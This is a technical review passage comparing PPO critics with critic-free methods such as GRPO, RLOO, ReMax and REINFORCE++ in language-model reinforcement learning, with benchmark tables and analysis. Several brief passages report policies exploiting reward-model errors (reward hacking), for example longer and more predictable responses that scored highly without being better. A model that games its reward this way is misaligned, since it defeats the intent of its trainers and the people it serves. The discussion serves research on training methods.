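Some training runs need neither limit. Clipping has no effect when training makes only one update per fresh batch. The reference penalty has no effect at β = 0, and very little while the policy remains close to the reference model. The survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) reports that Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open reasoning project, achieved large benchmark gains using ordinary PPO with λ = 1 and no KL penalty. The project checked answers with a simple rule, which, unlike a learned reward model, stays reliable when the policy moves away from its starting point.

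When both limits are inactive, only the learning rate and any cap on the gradient norm restrain an update. The limits become active when samples are several policy versions old. For their language-model agents, Wei and colleagues allowed a lag of up to four versions and discarded tokens whose ratio fell outside the range from 0.5 to 5. The same rule never discarded anything in their simulated control tasks, where every update used fresh samples.

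## Measurements: how accurate language-model critics are

Bootstrapping is worth the bias it adds only if the critic's predictions are close to the true values. Even a critic used only as a baseline has to work better than an average of sampled rewards to be worth training. Ordinary training logs aren't enough to measure the critic's accuracy, because they record one outcome per response, while the critic predicts an average over all possible continuations of a partial response. Several teams have therefore estimated the true values by repeated sampling and compared the critic's predictions with them.

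*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) found that value networks in simulated control tasks failed to fit the true value function, even though the algorithms that used them learned the tasks.

### Estimating the true value of a partial response

To check a critic's prediction for a partial response, a researcher lets the current policy finish the response many times, scores every ending and averages the scores. This is simple but takes a lot of compute. If 192 of 256 continuations reach the correct answer, the value is about 0.75, and a critic that predicts 0.5 is wrong by about 0.25. The continuations have to come from the policy in training, because another policy would have a different chance of success from the same point. The method suits language models well because the state is just the text so far, so feeding that text back into the model restores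 it exactly.

The averages also have sampling error. For a true value $p$ and $K$ continuations, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, which is at most 0.031 for 256 continuations and 0.044 for 128. The change in value between two points in a response is harder to measure than the value at one point, and its standard error can reach 0.063 with 128 continuations at each point.

A critic learns from much less evidence, because it is normally trained on each partial response only once, with a single outcome of 0 or 1 as the target. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a modified critic, shows that the prediction with the lowest expected squared error against this target is the true value. But the critic has to estimate a probability from single outcomes by generalising across similar but not identical texts.

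### The critic in a well-tuned PPO run

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They tuned PPO by searching over β, the batch size, the number of passes and λ, and found that λ = 1 worked best. They then sampled 256 continuations from each reasoning step of the 7B model's responses to MATH, a set of competition problems.

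A prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the value estimated from 256 samples. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65% during training. It made some large errors, predicting high values for partial responses that almost never succeeded and low values for ones that almost always did. The test is slightly too strict, because at a true value of 0.5 sampling noise would put about one perfect prediction in nine outside the margin, but this noise doesn't explain the large errors.

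Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested whether the critic could at least rank alternatives. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic rated highest the step with the highest sampled value. For most of training, its accuracy stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing. Its predictions also became worse towards the end of a response. The researchers suspect that the critic had memorised the openings, which resemble text from earlier in training, and couldn't generalise to the more varied later steps.

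This critic was good by the usual diagnostic, explained variance, which lay between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks. The two results are compatible because a critic can achieve high explained variance by predicting which prompts are easy. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 0.98 and the rest 0.02. A critic that predicts those two numbers and ignores the response has an explained variance of 0.92, but it cannot rank two next steps for the same prompt.

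### Replacing the critic with continuations

The VinePPO algorithm drops the critic and uses the measuring method to estimate values during training. At each reasoning step, it samples nine continuations from the current policy and uses their average reward as the value. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step receives that advantage. The policy update uses the continuations only to estimate values. Since they are independent of the original response, the gradient on fresh samples is unbiased however few continuations there are.

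An average of nine samples can never be within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, because the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9. The sampled estimates were still within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, so most of the states must have had values close to 0 or 1, where a few samples are enough. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most reasoning steps barely changed the chance of success.

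VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both problem sets, and its lead was larger on MATH than on the easier school problems. For a given training accuracy, its test accuracy was also higher. The table shows how much work it needed to match PPO's best result on the same hardware.

| Model | Time per iteration, compared with PPO | Gradient steps to match PPO's peak | Total time to match PPO's peak |
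|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | Up to 5 times as long | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | Up to 2 times as long | 2.8 times fewer | 1.51 times less |

It also saved the 112 GB of GPU memory that the 7B critic and its optimiser needed. Using nine continuations instead of one or three made each iteration slower but training faster overall.

These savings may not carry over to long responses. Sampling nine continuations from every step of a response with ten equal steps generates about 50 times as many tokens as the response itself. With twenty steps of the same size, it generates about 95 times as many. Kazemnejad and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which is short by the standards of later reasoning models.

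VinePPO changed slightly more than PPO's value estimates, although the VinePPO paper says that this was the only difference and that the comparison therefore isolates the effect of better credit assignment. At λ = 1, PPO's advantage is the final reward minus a prediction, whereas VinePPO's is the difference between two successive values, which corresponds to λ = 0 with reasoning steps as the actions. The gain therefore combines more accurate values with the noise reduction from bootstrapping. PPO could not have safely made the same switch with an inaccurate critic.

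### Critics that miss changes within a response

The explained-variance puzzle suggests that the critic predicts roughly how a response will turn out without identifying where it went right or wrong. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, measured this directly and called it value flattening. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with λ = 1 and no KL penalty, then sampled continuations from 19 points in each of 64 responses. They sampled 128 continuations per point, and up to 256 where the estimate was still uncertain.

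The sampled values often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while most changes in the critic's predictions were near zero and some had the wrong sign. As training went on, the critic became better at telling successful responses from failures, but its predictions varied less within each response. The same happened in FrozenLake, a grid game in which an agent crosses slippery ice to a goal without falling into holes. With the training settings fixed, predictions were smoother and less accurate in larger mazes.

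Li and colleagues offer two explanations. The first starts from the critic's loss. With λ = 1, all $T$ positions in a response have the same target $R$, and the squared error of the predictions $v_t$, with mean $\bar v$, splits into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T(v_t-\bar v)^2.$$

The second part penalises any variation within the response. Suppose the true values at three points are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the response succeeds. A critic that predicts these values has a loss of 0.31, while one that predicts 0.5 throughout has a loss of 0.25.

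The algebra is right, but it doesn't prove that the loss favours flat predictions overall. If the critic saw many continuations from each of the three points, the true values would have an average loss of 0.19 and the flat prediction 0.25. This follows from Wang and colleagues' result that the true value minimises the expected loss. The penalty can push a critic towards flat predictions only if the critic has too little data or capacity to learn the differences, as may well be true of one that sees each partial response once.

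The second explanation is redundancy. Neighbouring positions share nearly all their text, so they have similar internal representations and push the critic's parameters in similar directions. The team found that gradients were less alike for positions farther apart. A response of several thousand tokens may then act like a few examples counted thousands of times, all with the same outcome. But overlapping text can't be the cause in FrozenLake, because the state there is a position on the grid and contains no history.

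SP3O, a variant of PPO, computes the critic's loss at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, and adds a fourth at 95% if the response has at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the policy update is unchanged. After subtracting each response's mean, the critic's squared error was 36%, 11% and 21% lower than ordinary PPO's at the three points, respectively. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4B model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for the 8B model.

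Choosing the three points at random gave 36.6% with the 4B model, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Random points reduce the number of predictions in the variance penalty just as much as fixed ones do, so the penalty is probably not the main cause of the gain. Spacing and coverage of the end of the response seem to matter more. Training on 16 or 64 points also lost most of the gain.

### Predicting the direction of change

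Wang and colleagues tested a similar weakness at larger scale with Qwen3-8B-Base. At five stages of training, they took eight responses to each of 64 prompts, marked nine points in each response and sampled 128 continuations from each point. This came to 5.9 million continuations across PPO and their own method. They checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction from one point to the next as the value estimated from the continuations.

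PPO's critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first stage of training, about the same as chance, and 45.91% at the last. In one response, the false claim that an equation has only one solution reduced the chance of success, as estimated by sampling, by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

If the true value changes by 0.02 near 0.5, sampling noise gives the wrong direction about 37% of the time, so even a perfect critic would score well below 100%. The team repeated the analysis using only changes larger than one standard error, which removes some of this noise but not all. A critic with useful information about direction should still score clearly above 50%, and PPO's critic did not.

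Their remedy relies on a property of probabilities. Let $V_t$ be the chance of success before token $y_t$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}}=\log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t}+\log\frac{\Pr(y_t\mid\text{success})}{\Pr(y_t\mid\text{failure})},$$

where both probabilities on the right are also conditional on the text so far. If a token is three times as likely in responses that go on to succeed as in those that fail, it multiplies the odds of success by three. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.75, and a second such token raises it to 0.9.

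The TPPO critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the sum into a probability. It trains on the same final outcomes as an ordinary critic but uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicted probabilities, instead of squared error. An ordinary critic could in principle represent the same predictions, since any sequence of values can be written as a running sum, but it learns them differently. In the TPPO critic, each token's number affects all later predictions, so its gradient adds up their errors.

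For a controlled test, the team held the policy fixed and trained three critics on it.

| Critic | Correct direction, all nonzero changes | Correct direction, changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| Running sum, cross-entropy | 52.7% | 53.9% |

The improvement is small, but the effect on the policy was much larger. With eight responses per prompt, the average mathematics score rose from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% with TPPO for the 4B base model, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for the 8B model. With one response per prompt, which makes a group baseline impossible, the 8B model's score rose from 37.4% to 44.9%.

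Wang and colleagues also report that TPPO's advantages had the right sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's from the second stage on. This is weaker evidence of better tracking than the size of the gap suggests, because at λ = 1 a critic can get the sign right just by keeping its predictions strictly between 0 and 1. The advantage is then the outcome minus the prediction, so it is positive after a success and negative after a failure. TPPO's predictions always lie in that range, while an ordinary critic trained with squared error can predict 1.1, which gives a correct answer a negative advantage. Keeping predictions in range is useful, but a critic can do it without detecting where a response went wrong. In their ablation, training an ordinary critic with cross-entropy, which also keeps predictions in range, improved on PPO, but by less than the full method did.

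### Explained variance during training

Sampling millions of continuations is impractical for routine checks of a critic, but explained variance needs only numbers that PPO already computes. Pan and colleagues derived that a critic stops being better than the mean reward when its explained variance falls to zero. They also examined what happens in practice above and below zero.

One study trained a 3B model to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target, on a six-by-six grid. The critic's explained variance stayed near or below zero for about the first 150 of 500 steps. During those steps, the policy's gradients were unusually large, and its success rate was low and unstable. This is only a correlation, since a weak policy early in training could also produce poor results.

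Three interventions give better evidence that the critic was responsible. The first added random noise to the predictions of a converged critic on FrozenLake and continued training for 150 steps. The policy got worse as the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.3 to 1, 3 and 10, and it collapsed at 10. Independent noise doesn't change the expected gradient at λ = 1, so the damage came from variance. However, the test doesn't locate the threshold precisely. Returns in this game have a variance of at most about 0.3, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 already lowers explained variance by more than 3, and a standard deviation of 10 lowers it by more than 300.

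In the second intervention, the team replaced the critic's predictions with the mean reward for the first 50 steps on Sokoban and the first 25 on FrozenLake. In the third, they trained the critic alone for 200 steps before updating the policy. Both interventions made training faster and steadier on the two games.

EVPO uses the sign of explained variance to choose between the critic and the mean reward. The published algorithm computes explained variance separately for the responses to each prompt, while the Sokoban curve used all 128 responses in a batch. A critic whose predictions reflect only how hard each prompt is can have a high explained variance over a batch of different prompts, but its explained variance on any single prompt is exactly zero. EVPO would then use the mean reward for that prompt's responses, which contains the same information about difficulty.

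The table gives the best validation success rate on each task. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and the MATH task uses a 7B model trained on competition problems. StarPO-S is a PPO variant that discards the least informative groups of responses before each update. DAPO, like GRPO, has no critic.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | PPO | StarPO-S | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.139 | 0.156 | 0.162 | 0.314 | 0.455 | 0.604 |
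| FrozenLake | 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.207 | 0.611 | 0.359 | 0.684 |
| WebShop | 0.025 | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.252 | 0.178 | 0.303 |
| MATH | 0.332 | 0.379 | 0.385 | 0.373 | 0.371 | 0.416 |

PPO performed far better than GRPO on the three multi-turn tasks and about equally well on mathematics. EVPO performed best on every task. Lowering its threshold to −0.2 or −0.1 reduced performance, as did raising it to 0.1 or 0.2. Too high a threshold prevented the policy from using the critic later in training, while too low a threshold meant that the immature critic slowed the policy's learning at the start.

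The validation set had only 32 queries per task, with 16 attempts at each. On mathematics, PPO and GRPO differ by 3 answers out of 512, and EVPO leads PPO by 22. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so 512 attempts give much less information than 512 separate problems would. Taking the best checkpoint also inflates every method's score, especially when scores fluctuate. These problems could not plausibly explain the gap between 0.314 and 0.604 on Sokoban, but they leave the ordering on mathematics uncertain.

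GRPO's results on the games may also understate what it can do. Pan and colleagues chose the learning rate for each task by how much PPO improved on the untrained model, then used the same rate for GRPO. On Sokoban, GRPO also trained for fewer steps than PPO (400 against 500). GRPO scored 0.156, against 0.139 for the untrained model, and might have improved more with a learning rate chosen for it.

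### Why a poor value estimate can still be a useful baseline

On mathematics, PPO did not do much worse than methods without a critic, even if its critic can't rank next steps or follow changes within a response. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks. Only comparisons within a row are fair, because the two teams used different training problems.

| Study and base model | GRPO | PPO | PPO with the repaired critic |
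|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 4B | 39.3% | 37.6% | 45.6% |
| Li and colleagues, 8B | 47.9% | 48.5% | 50.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, 4B | 35.4% | 34.6% | 41.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, 8B | 38.5% | 37.5% | 45.9% |

All these PPO runs used λ = 1, so the critic was only a baseline and its errors could not bias the gradient on fresh samples. Such a critic helps if its squared error is below the break-even point, which it can achieve by predicting which prompts are hard. A critic that does only this, with a flat value across each response, is roughly equivalent to a group mean, which would explain why the final results of PPO and GRPO were so similar.

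A critic that does no better than chance on the ranking test could still be an excellent baseline at λ = 1. A token's baseline is then the prediction made before that token, so PPO never compares the critic's predictions for alternative next steps. With λ below 1, the advantage estimate also includes predictions made after the token, so the same weakness biases the estimate.

Even at λ = 1, errors in a baseline can affect the gradient. They average out over many responses, but Li and colleagues show that in a finite batch, errors in how the predictions vary within a response leave a random error in the gradient. Clipping also treats positive and negative advantages differently, so a prediction of 1.1 for a response that succeeds can change which tokens PPO clips. From the second update on a batch, such errors therefore need not average out.

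### From accuracy to final performance

A more accurate critic came with a better policy in all these studies, but the sizes of the two improvements were only weakly related. On the 8B model, TPPO raised the accuracy of predicted directions by about 2 percentage points in the controlled test and the mathematics score by 8.4. The measured accuracy may not be what helps the policy most, because it is an average that gives equal weight to the many steps that hardly affect the outcome and the few that decide it. A critic could improve on the decisive steps without changing this average much.

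Repairing a critic can also change the policy in other ways. SP3O's 4B policy repeated itself in 18.3% of its responses without the additional training point near the end of long responses, and in 1.1% with it. The average score rose by 1.5 points. Some of that gain may come from more responses ending properly, which the error in the critic's values doesn't measure.

Comparisons between finished runs have another weakness, because each critic judges text from its own policy. A better policy may produce responses whose outcomes are easier to predict, which would make its critic more accurate. Wang and colleagues addressed this by holding the policy fixed and, in a further check, by testing both critics on the same responses. Li and colleagues compared each critic with continuations from its own policy, so part of the 36% reduction in error could come from more predictable responses.

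All four teams trained models of at most 9 billion parameters on outcomes that a program could check. Pan and colleagues warn that explained variance may behave differently with a learned reward model. A reward model gives every response a graded score, so the critic gets some information about how weak a weak answer is. The critic can also start from the reward model's parameters, as in InstructGPT. Both could make values easier to learn than they are from a single right-or-wrong outcome after thousands of tokens.

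## Controlled experiments with learned preference rewards

With learned preference rewards, responses are often only a sentence or two long, and critics may perform differently than they do on checkable tasks. Few published experiments fix the reward model, the prompts and the starting policy and vary only the algorithm. The most detailed is from 2024 and uses models of about 7 billion parameters. Later tests with reward models have either left out PPO or used smaller models.

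### The set-up of *Back to Basics*

Ahmadian and colleagues asked which parts of PPO are still useful when the policy can already write well before reinforcement learning begins. They used two datasets. TL;DR contains Reddit posts with human-written summaries and 93,000 preference pairs. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH) has 112,000 pairs of assistant replies. They trained Pythia-6.9B on both and Llama-7B on HH, and all methods shared a reward model within each of these three combinations of model and data. The coefficient β was 0.03 for TL;DR and 0.10 for HH, and every method made two gradient steps per batch.

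The team measured success on 1,000 test prompts by average reward and win rate. The rewards came from the reward model used in training. The win rate was the share of prompts for which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to a reference response from the dataset, and the team took it at the checkpoint with the highest test reward.

### Bootstrapping and clipping tested separately

Before comparing whole algorithms, the team trained Llama-7B on HH using PPO with λ set to 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The training reward was highest at λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline, and fell with each reduction in λ. They conclude that variance is not a practical problem in RLHF, so reducing it is not worth the added bias.

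The sweep supports only the conclusion that, with this critic, the bias from bootstrapping outweighed the benefit of less noise. A more accurate critic would add less bias, and the team did not measure how accurate theirs was. In a 50-token response, the final reward has a weight of about 0.08 in the first token's advantage at λ = 0.95 and practically none at λ = 0.5. At the lower settings of λ, the learning signal for early tokens came almost entirely from the critic's predictions.

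Turning off clipping for both the policy and the critic had no meaningful effect on the reward. In the ordinary PPO runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average for every combination of model and dataset, partly because it can act only on the second of the two gradient steps. If the average covers both steps, up to 10% of the loss could be clipped on the second, which is still low. Removing the probability ratio as well, with λ = 1, slightly improved the reward.

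### Win rates from PPO to RLOO

The table arranges these changes as steps from PPO to RLOO. $k$ is the number of responses per prompt. The method in the second row, which Ahmadian and colleagues call vanilla policy gradient, keeps a learned critic but uses it only as a baseline. The last column gives the average length of the Llama models' responses on HH.

| Method | Change from the row above | TL;DR | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Length in tokens |
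|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |
| Critic as baseline only | No bootstrapping, probability ratio or clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE with a moving average | No critic, and one advantage for the whole response | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| RLOO, $k=2$ | A second response to each prompt, used as the baseline | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 |
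| RLOO, $k=4$ | Two more responses to each prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |

On average across the three combinations, removing bootstrapping, the ratio and clipping together adds 10.1 percentage points. Removing the critic adds 1.6, moving to RLOO with two responses adds 6.7, and going from two responses to four adds 0.6.

The 10.1 points are probably due to bootstrapping, since clipping made no meaningful difference when the team tested it separately. This suggests that the PPO runs in the table used a λ below 1. At λ = 1 and with clipping mostly inactive, PPO is nearly the same algorithm as the one in the second row, and a 20-point gap on HH with Llama would be hard to explain. A PPO user could therefore have obtained most of this gain by setting λ to 1.

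Comparing the second and third rows gives the fairest test of the critic, because both methods use one response per prompt. The version without a critic did slightly better each time, by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. With 1,000 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2 points if the judgements are independent, before counting any variation between training runs, so the three results are consistent with no difference. Even so, they are unfavourable to the critic. A critic that had learned which prompts tend to get high scores should have been a better baseline than a moving average, which treats all prompts alike. The critic also required training a second large model.

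RLOO with $k=2$ outperforms REINFORCE at the same number of steps partly because it generates twice as many responses and partly because each response gets a baseline specific to its prompt. In the earlier example with one easy and one hard prompt, together they would reduce the variance per prompt from 0.25 to 0.09. Doubling the number of responses accounts for a factor of 2 and the better baseline for only 1.4. The win rates come from runs with equal numbers of steps, so they don't show how REINFORCE would have done with the same number of responses as RLOO, spread over twice as many prompts.

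Going from two responses to four lowers the variance by another factor of three in that example, but it did not consistently improve the win rate, which rose by 3.7 points on TL;DR and 1.9 on HH with Llama, and fell by 3.9 on HH with Pythia. Lower gradient variance does not guarantee a better final policy, particularly when training optimises a reward model and GPT-4 judges the results.

The team also compared RLOO with RAFT, which samples several responses, keeps the one with the highest reward and fine-tunes the policy on it. RLOO with two responses had an average win rate of 61.3%, compared with 59.5% for RAFT with four. RAFT doesn't train on the responses it discards, whereas RLOO trains on all of them, making good ones more likely and bad ones less likely. When the team added random noise to the reward model's scores, RLOO's training reward also fell less than RAFT's, because noise can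 change which response RAFT selects.

### How strong the PPO baseline was

The Llama model trained with PPO wrote very short replies on HH. When a user asked why stretching too hard hurts, it answered in one sentence that this can cause soreness or injury. The model trained with RLOO and $k=4$ gave the same causes, explained them, and advised the user to stretch gradually.

GPT-4 was told to judge which response was more helpful, so very short replies were at a disadvantage. Among the seven methods that sample responses during training, including RAFT with $k=2$ and $k=4$, the order by win rate matches the order by length with one exception: RAFT with $k=4$ produced slightly longer replies than RLOO with $k=4$ but won slightly less often. Length does not fully explain the win rates, however. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without sampling new responses,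 produced replies averaging 104 tokens and won 61.9% of the time, slightly less often than RLOO.

Even if GPT-4 prefers longer answers, that cannot fully explain PPO's low win rate, because PPO also scored lower on the reward it was trained to maximise. On TL;DR, where the judge's instructions specified a concise summary, PPO was only 2.8 points behind the version that uses the critic as a baseline. The large gap on HH is therefore better evidence of a badly configured PPO run than of a general weakness in the algorithm.

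Bootstrapping could have taught the policy to stop early if the critic undervalued unfinished text. This is the likely cause of the shortened responses in Yuan and colleagues' runs. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) found in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that reward models score unfinished text low. In one summary, a 1-billion-parameter reward model gave scores between about −7 and −4 at most tokens before the end and 0.65 at the end-of-text token. The scores before the end were almost always negative for every policy and reward model they examined. Ahmadian and colleagues don't say whether their critic started as a copy of the reward model, so this explanation is a conjecture, but it fits both the short replies and the λ sweep.

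The team tuned PPO lightly, trying only two learning rates, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, for it and for the critic-as-baseline method. They tried three for RLOO and RAFT, but the extra value gave RLOO no advantage because they ended up using $10^{-6}$ for every method. That was the lowest rate they tried, so a lower one might have worked better, and some methods may have gained more from it than others. They also acknowledge that they did not check GPT-4's judgements against human ones or study over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the responses get worse.

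### How much tuning changes PPO

PPO can also work well on the same kind of data. Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's summarisation work with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, the largest of which Ahmadian and colleagues used on TL;DR. They used one learning rate, $3\times10^{-6}$, for supervised training, the reward model and PPO, without tuning it, and repeated the runs with four random seeds. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries improved with model size, and the two larger models outperformed a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. Huang and colleagues did not run REINFORCE or RLOO, so their results do not show whether PPO does better than a simpler method.

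"The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO" lists more than 20 implementation details, some of which affect PPO in particular. One is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If dropout is active, the same policy gives the same token a different probability each time, so PPO's ratios are not 1 even before the first update, and clipping acts on random noise. REINFORCE on fresh samples has no such ratio, but dropout would still make its KL penalty noisier, because the penalty also depends on the token's log-probability.

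Many programmers use the end-of-text token to pad short texts to a common length. Supervised training then ignores the real end-of-text token along with the padding, so the model never learns to end its summaries and often keeps writing. Correcting this would help REINFORCE as much as PPO. If only one algorithm's code had such a bug, comparing the two would reveal little about either algorithm.

In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work, Stiennon's team compared a critic that shared the policy's network with a separate one, and the separate critic performed clearly better. Sharing the network in PPO saves memory but may therefore reduce performance. The comparison does not show whether a separate critic is better than having none.

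*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) studied PPO's instability in 7-billion-parameter models, mostly on Chinese dialogue. In the basic PPO run, the reward rose and the loss converged steadily, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the responses better. The policy had found patterns that the reward model scored highly. Its responses became longer and more predictable, and its KL divergence from the starting model grew. PPO failed in the opposite way in Ahmadian's experiment, where its responses were too short and their rewards too low.

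The researchers then tried many modifications one at a time. Normalising and clipping either the rewards or the advantages made training steadier for a while, but the policy still began to drift in longer runs. Only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus kept training stable in long runs, and the entropy bonus was very sensitive to its settings. They call the KL penalty critical to stability and contrast this with Anthropic's earlier work, which used a much smaller coefficient and found no significant effect.

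The complete recipe, PPO-max, normalises and clips rewards, adds the KL penalty, and trains the critic before the first policy update. It also clips the critic's loss and limits the size of the gradient. Training remained stable for 10,000 steps. On prompts about harmful topics, human evaluators preferred the English model trained with PPO-max 62% of the time and its supervised starting model 5% of the time. On prompts that tested helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%.

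These results show that PPO depends heavily on its settings, but most of the effective changes are not specific to PPO. Without a KL penalty, any algorithm that is good at raising the reward can exploit errors in the reward model. The simple KL-penalised policy gradient already has this penalty, and it can also use normalised rewards and a limit on the gradient. Only the changes to the critic correct a problem that the simple method doesn't have. Zheng and colleagues found that starting the critic from the reward model or from the supervised model gave similar results, while training the critic in advance made PPO more stable. They tested no algorithm without a critic, and they say they aimed for stability rather than the best final performance.

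### ReMax and the number of settings

In the ReMax paper, Li and colleagues make a similar case to *Back to Basics*. Generating a response is fast compared with a step in many simulated environments, the chosen token determines the next state, and the reward arrives only at the end. They argue that PPO was built for harder conditions and doesn't exploit these properties. ReMax, which uses a greedy-response baseline, also saves memory and time.

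They report that ReMax matches or surpasses PPO, "possibly due to simpler hyper-parameter tuning". ReMax doesn't have PPO's clipping threshold, λ, critic learning rate or number of passes over each batch. Testing every combination of just three values for each of these four settings would take 81 training runs, which few teams have the compute to do with a 7-billion-parameter model. When compute is limited, a simple method can perform better because its users get closer to its best settings. If this explanation is correct, a team with more compute, or with good settings from an earlier project, should see a smaller difference between the two methods.

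In the best-known ReMax result, a Mistral-7B model trained with the method had a win rate of 94.78% against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, a set of test instructions, and scored 7.739 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. Both scores were the best for an open 7-billion-parameter model at the time. They show that training without a critic can produce a strong assistant, but not how much of its quality came from ReMax, because the starting model, the reward model and the prompts also contributed.

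### Normalising by prompt or by batch

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, agree with removing the critic but dispute how other critic-free methods scale their advantages. The basic form of REINFORCE++ generates one response per prompt and replaces GRPO's group mean and standard deviation with those of the whole batch, which may contain 1,024 responses or more. It keeps PPO's clipped objective, so it is PPO with a batch average in place of the critic rather than the simple policy gradient.

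They give three reasons not to scale advantages by each prompt's standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on the same few rewards that it divides, so the scaled advantage is biased. When a prompt's responses all score about the same, the standard deviation approaches zero and, they say, the advantage explodes. Finally, the policy learns to beat its other responses to the same prompt rather than to score well overall.

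The bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, and it shrinks as more responses are used to compute that standard deviation. RLOO only subtracts a mean, so the proof doesn't apply to it, although Hu's team lists RLOO among the affected methods.

The advantages cannot literally explode either. For a group of $G$ responses, dividing by the group's standard deviation limits every advantage to

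$$|A_i|\le\sqrt{G-1},$$

which is 1.73 for groups of four and 2.65 for groups of eight. The real problem is the reweighting that Wei and colleagues criticised for continuous rewards. Scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 produce the same advantages as scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1, namely 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Differences of 0.01 are probably errors of the reward model, so GRPO trains on noise at full strength. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation keeps small differences small.

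The third objection applies to the division, which changes how much each prompt counts, but not to RLOO's subtraction, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

Hu and colleagues tested their method with a reward model trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts and evaluated it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

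| Method | Responses per prompt | Score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax | 1, plus a greedy one | 45.1 | 805 |

GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, tied with REINFORCE++ and scored above RLOO, which omits this step. These scores are therefore not evidence that the division does much harm. They also show that a single response per prompt can be enough, even with a baseline that doesn't account for prompt difficulty. Responses in this test were more than ten times as long as the HH replies in *Back to Basics*, so critic-free training on preference rewards can work for answers longer than one sentence.

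GRPO's reward rose quickly while its policy moved away from the reference model faster than REINFORCE++'s did, which the researchers interpret as reward hacking. The difference in KL penalties may also have contributed, since REINFORCE++ puts the $k_1$ estimator in the reward and GRPO normally puts the $k_3$ estimator in the loss.

PPO was not part of this comparison, but Hu's team included it in a test on mathematics with a Python tool, where a program checks the answer. Averaged over five competition problem sets, PPO scored 21.9% and GRPO 22.6%. A version of REINFORCE++ that subtracts the group mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation scored 24.1%. The researchers also cite ScaleRL, a much larger independent study, which found batch-level scaling "slightly superior" to prompt-level scaling. The choice between batch-level and prompt-level scaling seems to have a small effect in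 ordinary training.

### A 2026 test with a small reward model

*BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) directly compares PPO and GRPO using a learned reward. The 0.1-billion-parameter (approximate) reward model scores text from 0 to 1 by how socially biased it is. The researchers trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with no earlier RLHF, for three passes over 20,999 prompts, and GRPO used four responses per prompt.

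| Test | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 2 | GRPO, groups of 4 | GRPO, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD, toxicity (lower is better) | 0.0293 | 0.0268 | 0.0243 | 0.0140 | 0.0124 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity (lower is better) | 0.0282 | 0.0262 | 0.0242 | 0.0198 | 0.0115 |
| BBQ, correct answers to ambiguous questions | 27.5% | 30.0% | 27.8% | 31.2% | 37.8% |

GRPO with groups of four did better than PPO on all three tests. With groups of two, it did slightly better than PPO on two tests and worse on the third. The number of responses per prompt therefore matters here at least as much as the absence of a critic. With groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation also turns any two different scores into advantages of 1 and −1, so the policy learns which response was better but not by how much.

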